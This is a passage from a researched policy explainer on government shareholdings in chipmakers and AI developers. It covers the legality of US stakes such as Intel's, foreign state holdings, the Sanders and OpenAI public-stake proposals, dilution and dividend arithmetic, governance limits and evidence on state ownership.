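The spread of such deals has raised worries about favouritism. The Cato Institute (2026) cited a ProPublica report that White House adviser Peter Navarro had pushed the Pentagon for an equity deal with Vulcan Elements. 1789 Capital, the venture firm of the president's son Donald Trump Jr., had invested in Vulcan.

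### Are the US deals legal?

The administration has not published a detailed legal basis for its stakes. It relies on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act (which lets presidents support industries the armed forces need) and other supply chain laws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* contrasts these with the few laws that do provide for equity, such as those behind the Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. GAO's summary of the CHIPS programme lists direct funding, loans and loan guarantees, but not share purchases, as the help Commerce may provide.

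The best argument for the deals is that the companies agreed to them. Lawfare contrasts them with President Harry Truman's 1952 seizure of steel mills, which the owners resisted and the Supreme Court struck down. But consent only settles whether the government took something by force. An agency also needs authority from Congress for how it uses public money, even when a company agrees to the deal.

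In 2025 the administration read the CHIPS Act strictly when it cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit that the previous administration had created to run a chip research centre. It cancelled the award because Congress had not specifically authorised such a body. The decision relied on a statute about corporations that act as government agencies. Intel does not act as one, so the precedent does not make the Intel stake illegal, but it does make it harder for the administration to argue that the CHIPS Act allows whatever it does not forbid.

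As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on the Intel stake, and none of the three recommendations in GAO's August audit concerned the legality of equity stakes. The main legal test is Paisner's lawsuit, which has a hearing due on 10 December. He says the contract is void and wants Intel to cancel the shares. He is suing on Intel's behalf, unlike the plaintiff in the AIG claim that failed on appeal. He argues that asking the directors to sue first would have been futile because they approved the deal under threat. Intel told investors at the outset that a court or Congress could find the transaction unauthorised.

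Congress may settle whether the Pentagon can legally take equity in future deals. At a hearing, Senator Jack Reed called the legal basis of the Pentagon's existing stakes "questionable" (Defense One, 2026). In June, Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) described a draft defence bill that would let a Pentagon lending office take equity, subject to an oversight board and briefings to Congress. The Senate draft also proposed an account, which Reason (2026) called a slush fund, for investments of up to $500 million in minerals and battery companies. The need for such clauses suggests that existing law is at best unclear.

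### Gulf, European and Asian holdings

The US government mostly holds shares in hardware and minerals companies, while Gulf governments have also invested in AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor founded in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It was one of the first four backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, alongside SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI. In October 2025 MGX joined BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft in a $40 billion agreement to buy Aligned Data Centers, which Kuwait's state fund also backed. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's fund controls Humain, which builds data centres in the kingdom and invested $3 billion in xAI before SpaceX acquired xAI.

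These investors have disclosed few percentages and appear to have little formal control. US law gives them a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government departments, can review even a small foreign stake in a critical technology company if it comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets. Passive investors can still have influence. In a 2025 memo that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that hoping for further investment might make it harder to resist an investor's wishes.

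Data centres in the Gulf give these governments more direct control than their shares do. OpenAI and its partners are building a large one in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. Even without a stake in OpenAI, the United Arab Emirates could apply its own law to that site, and the US government could withhold licences for more chips.

Norway's oil fund has a stake in Nvidia that is one of the largest government holdings in AI but attracts little attention. At the end of 2024, the fund owned about 1.3% of the company, worth more than $40 billion, well above the current value of the US stake in Intel. The fund votes its shares, but it invests in thousands of companies for their returns and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. Singapore's GIC is a more active investor and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

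European governments own more of the chip industry than of AI developers. France and Italy together hold 27.5% of STMicroelectronics, which makes chips for cars, factories and power supplies, and each nominates members of its supervisory board. Even a large state shareholder with board nominees can be overruled. In 2025 the board rejected Italy's candidate, and the chief executive stayed even though the Italian finance minister had publicly turned against him. The French state bank Bpifrance also has a small holding in the AI developer Mistral, whose biggest outside investor is ASML.

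Japan has gone further than either. In 2024 the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation bought all of JSR, which makes the light-sensitive chemicals needed to print advanced chips. The Japanese government has also put ¥100 billion of equity into Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce leading-edge chips from 2027, and took a golden share. Like TSMC in 1987, Rapidus is a new chipmaker with state backing, but it has to catch up with TSMC. China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024 and owns part of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. The fund's investments help pay for factories that cannot buy the best foreign machines because of export controls.

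| Holder | Company | Size | Rights | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Intel | 9.9%, about $27.3 billion | Votes mostly with the board, no seat, conditional warrants | Chipmaking in the US |
| US Defense Department | MP Materials | About 15%, including a warrant | Convertible preferred shares, with a separate price guarantee | Rare-earth magnets |
| US government | U.S. Steel | One golden share | Vetoes and one director | Steel production and jobs |
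| US government | Nvidia and AMD | No shares; 15% of some China sales agreed in 2025, 25% tariff in 2026 | None in the companies | Revenue from permitted exports |
| US Commerce Department | USA Rare Earth | $277 million of equity, plus warrants | Not published in full | Minerals and magnets |
| US Commerce Department | xLight, SandboxAQ, I-Pulse | Equity for $900 million of awards | Not published in full | Chip research |
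| US government | Westinghouse | 20% of distributions above $17.5 billion | May require a flotation | Nuclear power |
| Taiwan's National Development Fund | TSMC | 6.37% | One director | Founding investment |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Stargate | Mostly undisclosed | Little known control | Returns and access to AI |
| Norway's oil fund | Nvidia | About 1.3% (end of 2024) | Ordinary votes | Returns |
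| France and Italy | STMicroelectronics | 27.5% together | Board nominations | European chipmaking |
| Japanese government | Rapidus | ¥100 billion of equity | Golden share | Advanced chips made in Japan |
| China's Big Fund | SMIC and others | Varies by company | Varies by company | Independence from foreign chips |

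## What has been proposed for public ownership of AI developers?

As of early December 2026, the US government, unlike several Gulf states, had no announced stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI (now part of SpaceX). American politicians and executives spent much of 2026 discussing how the US public might get a share. No developer has publicly agreed to give the public one, and Congress has passed no law requiring it.

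OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea first. He pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. OpenAI then proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the fund would invest in frontier developers and companies that use AI, and could pass its returns on to households.

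### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a far larger plan in early June in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and released a bill on 18 June. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares, enough to leave the Treasury with 50% of each company. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the fund. It would pay no cash, but each existing shareholder's percentage stake would halve.

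The tax would reach beyond AI labs to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office put the fund's value at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), which implies that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is about 6% of that, so most of the fund would probably consist of shares in chip and cloud businesses. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have to split off their AI businesses within 90 days, whereas AT&T had almost two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s.

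Sanders wants the shares to bring control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote them and appoint as many directors as its stake allows. The president would choose the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders submit, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but this would be difficult to police because the same seven people would pick directors for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business.

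Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, although Sanders could reintroduce it.

### A small voluntary stake

On 5 June, between Sanders's announcement and his bill, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. According to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), he first brought up the Intel deal and later talked about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the companies. When a reporter named Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, Trump said "all of them" were coming to the White House, probably the following week.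 NOTUS found that the companies had not heard of such a meeting.

Trump gave no percentage and did not explain how the shares would change hands. Industry sources guessed that the companies would donate 1% to 5%, according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for this. Fortune cited a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them towards Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that a 2025 law created.

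The 5% figure comes from the Financial Times report of 2 July on Altman's suggestion. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) adds that a new public vehicle would hold the shares and pay nothing for them. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who described them as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware.

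Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, discuss more self-interested motives, such as winning over the president or securing government contracts. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. The timing partly supports the sceptics, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. But Altman had been making the same suggestion for more than a year, so the dispute over those models can't be the whole explanation.

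Anthropic has supported the general aim without offering any shares. Axios cites an Anthropic paper in favour of "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. But both Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a government stake in the company, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

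In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, and the government did not take a stake as part of the sale.

### Who would pay for the shares?

Giving the government new shares costs the company no cash, but it reduces the value of existing shareholders' holdings. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has 950 million shares. To give the government 5%, it issues 50 million new ones. The business is still worth $1 trillion, but the existing shareholders now own 95% of it, so they have lost $50 billion between them. They include employees paid partly in shares and, once the company is listed, people whose pension funds hold the shares. Founders could spare the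 other shareholders this loss by donating their own shares instead.

A board that gives away $50 billion needs a good reason, or its shareholders may sue. The obvious reason is that the government's goodwill is worth that much to the company. If so, the public may be giving something up in return, by accepting gentler regulation of the company or more generous contracts for it.

If the government buys the shares, taxpayers provide the $50 billion and receive shares worth about the same amount. They gain only if the shares earn more than the government pays to borrow. Since November the government has been able to buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, provided Congress supplies the money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and a concurrent private sale. The shares sold at $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November.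 A $50 billion government order would equal more than 40% of what Anthropic had just raised, and would probably push the price up before the government had finished buying.

Existing shareholders bear the cost of a tax paid in shares, as they do with a gift of shares, but they can't refuse the tax. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, notes that Sanders's bill would override the company rules that normally require boards or shareholders to approve new shares. Under the bill, shareholders of a $1 trillion company would give up half of it, worth $500 billion.

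The bill would also make it expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares later. Whenever it issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. In the same example, the fund and the private shareholders each hold $500 billion of the company after the tax. If the company then sells new shares for $10 billion, it is worth $1,010 billion, and the fund's half is worth $505 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $495 billion, so they lose $5 billion for every $10 billion the company raises. A developer that needs huge sums for data centres would have a strong reason to borrow instead. The rule also covers shares for employees, so paying staff in stock would cost more.

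The government can also demand shares as a condition of a subsidy or contract, as it did with Intel. With a subsidy, taxpayers provide the money and shareholders give up part of the company. With a contract, the company may be able to raise its price to make up for the shares, in which case taxpayers have paid for them without being shown the cost. The government can avoid this most easily when it has several suppliers to choose from, because a company that raises its price may lose the work.

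Congress would probably have to act even if a developer volunteered to give the government shares. Axios makes this point about a deal with the AI labs, and the rules on public money support it. Federal agencies must normally hand the money they receive to the Treasury, and only Congress can decide to spend it. Without a new law, the president could perhaps accept a gift of shares, but he could not use it to send everyone a yearly payment.

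### What would each person receive?

A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million people. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value annually, each person would get about $6 a year. The table applies the same 4% to other holdings.

| Public holding | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
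| 5% of a $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 5% of all the businesses in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 |
| 50% of the same businesses | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |

Sanders's office promises more than $1,000 a year, assuming a payout of 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the bill does not guarantee this payment. It authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund each year, after costs, and Congress could choose to fund healthcare or housing instead of paying individuals. A payout may not force the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from company dividends or from sales the commission chose to make. Young technology companies rarely pay large dividends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but puts its commitments to buy computing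 power at roughly $800 billion.

The usual model for paying citizens is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska's voters approved it by constitutional amendment in 1976, and it received its first money in 1977, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. The state pays in part of its oil and mineral income and invests it widely. Residents have received a dividend since 1982, and the figures in Sanders's bill range from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The amount depends partly on markets and partly on Alaska's legislature, which decides each year how to divide the fund's payout between dividends and public services, so a larger dividend can mean less money for schools.

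Norway's oil fund buys shares, bonds and property abroad. The government expects to spend about 3% of the fund's value in an average year through the ordinary budget, so Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than direct payments. The state also owns 67% of the oil company Equinor directly, outside the fund, and pays its Equinor dividends into the fund. Norway is thus gradually turning a risky interest in one industry into small holdings in thousands of companies.

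An AI fund like the one Sanders proposes would be invested in a single industry, so its payments would fall if AI shares crashed. People who relied on the payments would lose income, even though the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares and Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The best argument for concentrating the fund this way is that it would insure workers against the success of AI. If AI takes over many jobs and makes its owners enormously rich, the fund would pay most when people needed it most. OpenAI's version would spread the risk somewhat by also investing in companies that use AI.

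A stake held by the Treasury, as Commerce holds the Intel shares, is easier to set up than a fund that pays dividends to households. Ministers can sell the stake to reduce government borrowing, or keep it. But $50 billion is less than three days of federal spending, and few citizens would notice where it went. A dividend fund is more visible, and politicians would find it harder to divert the money because voters would notice a smaller cheque. It also gives every household a reason to want AI share prices to rise, which could make strict regulation less popular.

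In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Scott Stanford objects that all these proposals leave the shares with the government. Bessent's accounts and Anthropic's would come closer to ownership by individuals, who might eventually be able to sell. But the accounts would not make the sums any larger, and $147 is a small amount of savings.

Axios quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, who proposes a tax instead: "JUST. TAX. THEM." The US government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. Raising that rate to 25% for AI developers would leave their shareholders with 75 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79, a cut of about 5%. This would give the government roughly the same claim on future profits as a 5% stake, without a fund or any argument over shareholder votes. The one financial advantage of shares is that the government could sell some of them before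 those profits arrive. OpenAI's valuation, for example, already reflects profits that investors expect many years from now.

### What control would the shares carry?

Anthropic's IPO shows how little say a large shareholder may have. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each public share has one vote. Through Founder LLC, seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything except the election of most directors (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*; Lichtenberg, 2026).

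A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says the trust's members have no financial stake in the company and are there to balance its financial success against its public mission. The founders keep control until Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Mowshowitz adds that until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

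If the government bought 5% of the votes not held by the founders, it would have about 2.5% of the total (5% of 49.9%). Even if it bought all of those votes, the founders could still outvote it on most matters. For $50 billion, it would get a board seat only if Anthropic agreed. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) raises the structure as an issue for private investors, who have the same problem. OpenAI's ordinary shareholders have little more control, since under its 2025 restructuring the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board.

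Sanders's bill would require companies to give the Treasury half of every class of share, whatever their charters provide. Anthropic would presumably have to give it a second Class F share and half of whatever stock lets the trust elect directors, although the founders would surely fight that reading in court. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder decision but not force one through.

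Reports of the 5% idea mention no votes, vetoes or board seats. If the shares came on the terms that Anthropic gave its public investors, the government would have no power as a shareholder to stop the developer from releasing a model the government considered dangerous.

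## Does government ownership make AI safer or more secure?

Some supporters of government stakes want a reliable supply of chips, minerals and electricity. Others want to restrain companies whose models could be dangerous. Government ownership should be judged separately against each aim, because Intel could become a dependable chipmaker without making any AI model safer.

### Supply and patient capital

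*Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, by Wessner and Tutino, describes the US stakes as attempts to reduce dependence on China. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, thinks government shareholdings are generally a bad idea. But in a Kent Clark Center survey of economists, he called the Intel stake the "least worst option" because the United States can't rely on TSMC and Samsung "given their location".

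Owning Intel shares does not produce any chips, though, and the government gave up some of its power over the company in exchange for the shares. Besides the construction milestones, it dropped the claw-back and profit-sharing terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant, according to Fortune. The MP Materials deal probably does more for supply, but only because of its price guarantee, which the government could have offered without buying shares.

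Intel may have gained more from the government's help in finding customers. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, describes this help as pressure on other companies. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel manufacture Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which was still unconfirmed in mid-August 2026. Nvidia and SpaceX also announced partnerships with Intel, reportedly after similar pressure.

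A supporter could reply that the stake is meant to help Intel win customers, since a chip factory without big customers will close. But Trump's leverage over Apple came from tariffs, which he would have controlled even if the government owned none of Intel. The shares gave him a reason to use that leverage for one company, at the possible expense of Apple and other chipmakers.

Governments can also supply patient capital, meaning money from an investor who can wait many years for a return. Private investors often avoid the first factory of a new kind, which may cost billions before it sells anything. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, complains that the United States buys stakes only in crises and sells them as fast as it can, so officials never learn to manage them well. The case for patient capital fits xLight, which needs years to develop its light source, but not Anthropic,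 which had just raised more than $100 billion from private investors.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, add that equity deals are fast. A green energy fund under Biden took two years to commit its grants, and Trump canceled it before the recipients had the money. The Intel deal took weeks, but only because Congress had already provided the money for grants, and a court may still undo the deal.

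Wilkins and Tucker call revenue "a fairly small part" of the case for public stakes. Selling shares to raise cash also reduces a government's voting control, as the tax law professor Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* Avi-Yonah would therefore add a golden share and use it to regulate the companies.

### What a small shareholder can learn and change

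A government shareholder might learn of a dangerous project early enough to stop it, but probably not through a passive stake in a listed company. Passive shareholders in such companies get the same reports as everyone else, so officials would normally learn about a new model when the public did.

The US government has obtained better information through regulation, without owning any part of the companies involved. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) A new president can end this kind of access, as Trump did when he revoked the order in January 2025, but a new president can also sell the government's shares.

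A contract could also give the government access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work, sometimes before outsiders know it exists. It suggests the government could help protect the company's computers and buildings. To design that protection, officials would need to know what the model can do, so the company would have a reason to show them.

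A board seat would give the government more than a passive stake does. State directors in Chinese internet companies can learn of plans before launch. But an American director normally owes the company confidentiality and may not be free to pass what the board hears to a safety regulator. The director would also depend on the company to report problems to the board. The government got no warning of the faulty ignition switch while it was a shareholder in General Motors, although some of the company's engineers knew about it.

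Several critics think a small stake gives the government too much influence. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* argues that managers want to please both shareholders and regulators, so when the government is both, "passivity becomes a legal fiction". The Council on Foreign Relations likewise describes the US government as an activist investor despite its small holdings. The R Street Institute goes further, saying that governments with golden shares "consistently intervene". However, Britain apparently never used its veto at Anglo-Persian, even though the government held a majority of the shares.

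If a passive stake does give the government informal influence, that influence may not favour safety. Managers who want to please the government will do what current officials seem to want, which may be caution or a faster launch and a higher share price.

Advocates and critics of government ownership both cite Norway. Wilkins and Tucker praise its oil fund for using its votes to limit executive pay and press companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, say that Norway's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener and that dependence on them has held back the government's climate policy. Both accounts can be true. The fund spreads its money over thousands of companies and can risk a dispute with any one of them, while the Norwegian state also owns two thirds of the oil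 company Equinor. But ownership can't fully explain the state's dependence on oil, because Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and would depend on them even if it owned no shares.

Investors' legal duties might give shareholders another kind of influence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that once someone has publicly named an AI risk, trustees who ignored it can't later say that nobody knew. This could matter to a pension fund whose members can sue, but it would matter much less to the Commerce Department, since taxpayers generally can't sue over a bad public investment.

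A stronger safety argument supports much more government involvement than owning shares. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies protect their systems less well than states do, have too few safeguards against misuse and face strong pressure to race. It proposes a public-private partnership, led by the United States with its allies, that would train frontier models at a single site under several decision-makers. Unlike a 10% stake, this plan would change who guards the model weights and who approves a training run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that a government could gain similar control without nationalising any company, by monopolising the computing power needed for the largest training runs.

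### Favouritism, rescue and foreign distrust

Bernie Sanders's plan met opposition from well beyond libertarian think tanks. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, attacked public stakes as short-sighted in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax", according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

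Favouritism is the complaint with the most examples. Lincicome notes that the Pentagon invested $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket-motor business, and that three months later the administration and Lockheed Martin gave L3Harris two contracts that the company called its largest to date. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after his government bought its stake. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

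None of this proves that the stakes caused the contracts. The Pentagon might have bought the same motors from L3Harris anyway, since it presumably invested because it wanted more of them. Wilkins and Tucker agree that corruption is a risk, but answer that companies already spend heavily on politics when the government owns no stake in them, and that Congress could supervise how officials use their votes. A law like the senator's could also set conflict-of-interest rules, which the existing deals lack.

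In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) worry that a government shareholder could influence what chatbots tell people and obtain users' data. They also describe how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product. The government owned no Anthropic shares then, so it can apply this kind of pressure without a stake, though a large stake with board seats could let it do so more quietly.

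A government stake may also look like a promise of rescue. Lenders who expect the Treasury to save a company will charge it less interest than its business justifies, and its managers may then take bigger risks. The Cato Institute warns of "infinite life support for a zombie company". Lincicome adds that an unbacked rival looks riskier by comparison and so pays more to borrow. Government shareholding isn't the only cause of the problem, because investors may expect a rescue of any company the armed forces depend on. But a stake would make it harder for a president to let the company fail, since voters would see a public investment disappear.

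Government ownership could make foreign governments and customers distrust a company. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that the government's stake could expose it to "foreign subsidy laws or otherwise", according to Tom's Hardware and PYMNTS. The EU, for instance, can investigate companies that receive subsidies from foreign governments. An AI developer could have more to lose than Intel, because foreign customers send it confidential documents and may not want the US government to own part of the company that reads them. However, the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off without owning a stake in the company.

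### What studies of state ownership found

Most research on state ownership concerns companies that a government controlled. In 2001, the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed studies of privatisation and concluded that private companies were generally more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Many of the studies compared a company's results before and after its sale. Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the new owner from other changes at the time, such as new competition. Governments may also have sold their most promising companies first.

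*Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025) proposes that private companies do better where people have broadly equal access to the land, loans and equipment they need to compete, and that publicly owned ones do better elsewhere. By that test, the case for public ownership is stronger for making the most advanced chips, which TSMC dominates, than for developing frontier models, where several companies compete. But few newcomers can afford to train a frontier model, so access is hardly equal there either.

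Political influence is clear at state-owned banks. In a 2005 study of emerging markets, Serdar Dinç found that these banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks, by about 11% of the state banks' total loans. A politician with influence over an AI company might similarly want a new data centre announced before an election.

Studies of borrowing costs give mixed results. Ginka Borisova and colleagues examined company bonds from 43 countries between 1991 and 2010 and found that government ownership was usually associated with higher borrowing costs, which is consistent with investors fearing political interference. During financial crises it was associated with lower costs, perhaps because investors expected governments to rescue companies they owned. In *State Misallocation*, Cusolito, Fattal-Jaef and colleagues found that state-backed firms in 24 European countries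 had cheaper finance from 2010 to 2016, a period that included the euro crisis. Each extra percentage point of direct government shareholding lowered average production costs by 0.02% through cheaper finance. If the effect is proportional, a 10% stake would lower them by 0.2%.

Research on minority stakes is more relevant to the AI proposals. Kateryna Holland found that listed companies' share prices rose on average when a government announced an investment in them. Prices rose when the buyer was an industrial or financial arm of government but fell when it was a political one, according to Butt (2020) in *Government Investment in Publicly Traded Firms (Summary)*. Shareholders lost $14 billion over 25 years on the announcements by political buyers, according to Purdue University (2019), and five years later the companies they invested in had become smaller, less profitable and less efficient.

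In 2015, Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and Megginson similarly found that share prices rose less when a sovereign wealth fund invested than when a comparable private investor did. The gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. So board seats and larger government-controlled stakes, which might let a government restrain an AI company, also appear to cost the company's shareholders the most.

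The evidence on the 2025 US stakes is much weaker. In August 2026 Fortune reported that Intel's shares had risen by more than 300% in a year and MP Materials' by 87% since its deal. The investment bank Jefferies noted that Lithium Americas' shares had fallen by about half and those of the quantum companies had gradually declined. Lincicome cites a Cato estimate that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if it had only kept pace with other chip companies, but concedes that Intel's own recovery plan explains some of the difference.

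Finance economists are mostly pessimistic about government shareholdings. According to the Cato Institute, 46% of those in the Kent Clark survey agreed that US government stakes measurably harm company performance, and nearly 60% agreed that such stakes substantially harm corporate governance. When the pollsters gave more weight to confident answers, these figures rose to 67% and 82%. These are opinions rather than measurements, and some respondents made exceptions. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought a small non-voting stake would probably have no measurable effect. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia said there was "little hard evidence for partial ownership".

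Nearly all of this work measures profits, efficiency, borrowing costs or share prices, and none of it measures safety. If a government used its shareholder votes to delay a dangerous model, the delay would count as a failure by these measures because it slowed the company's growth. The studies are good evidence that political owners make companies less profitable, but they don't show whether the public would be better off.

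### When the owner can also order a shutdown

Suppose the government owns 10% of an AI developer worth $500 billion, and an official is considering an order that would cut the company's value by a fifth, or $100 billion. If the government owned no shares, private shareholders would bear the whole loss. With the 10% stake, they would lose $90 billion and the government's own order would cost it $10 billion. The government would be poorer even if it kept its shares, though it would realize the loss only if it sold them.

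Ten billion dollars is less than a day of federal spending, so the sum alone might not sway anyone. But a president who had boasted about the investment might hate to announce the loss.

Corporation tax already gives the government an interest in the company. Avi-Yonah recalls that the economist Dean Baker described the 21% tax as a kind of partnership. If the developer's lost profits would all have been taxable at that rate, the same order would cost the Treasury about $27 billion in future tax (100 × 0.21 / 0.79). But when customers switch to another American company, the Treasury can tax that company's profits instead, which doesn't make up for the fall in the value of its shares. A stake in a single developer therefore gives the government a reason to protect that developer in particular.

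The 5% proposal would reduce this bias if every leading developer gave the government the same share. But the government would then gain if the developers competed less. American Action Forum raised the same objection to Bernie Sanders's plan.

In *Equity as Tribute* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a passive stake can also improve the government's decisions by correcting for politicians who may care too little about shareholders' losses. In the example, an official who ignores shareholders would order a shutdown to prevent even $1 billion of expected damage. An official who counts the government's own $10 billion loss would do so only if the expected damage exceeded that amount. But an official who already gives full weight to the shareholders' $100 billion loss might count the government's part twice and wait until the expected damage reached $110 billion. A stake therefore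 helps when officials are too eager to shut systems down, but does harm when they are already reluctant.

Gans also shows why a company's consent is weak evidence that a deal benefits it. If a government stake led to gentler regulation that raised a company's value from $500 billion to $550 billion, the owners could give away 5% and still come out ahead, with shares worth $522.5 billion. If the government instead threatened a rule that would cut the company's value to $400 billion, then offered to drop the threat in return for 15%, the owners would accept because their remaining 85% would be worth $425 billion. But they would be $75 billion worse off than before the threat. Both deals look voluntary, but Gans calls equity obtained through this second kind of pressure "tribute".

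A state can also change the law to increase the value of its own shares. Pargendler's *State Ownership and Corporate Governance* examines how the state's role as a shareholder can damage company law for everyone else. In 1997, while privatising companies, Brazil removed a rule that had let small shareholders sell on the same terms as the controlling shareholder when control of a company changed hands. The state could then keep more of the price buyers paid for control.

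### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a useful warning about combining promotion with regulation, although it did not own shares in power companies. Congress created it in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law then opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

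US leaders feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore paid for research and waived fuel charges for seven years, while private companies paid for the plants. In 1955 commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology.

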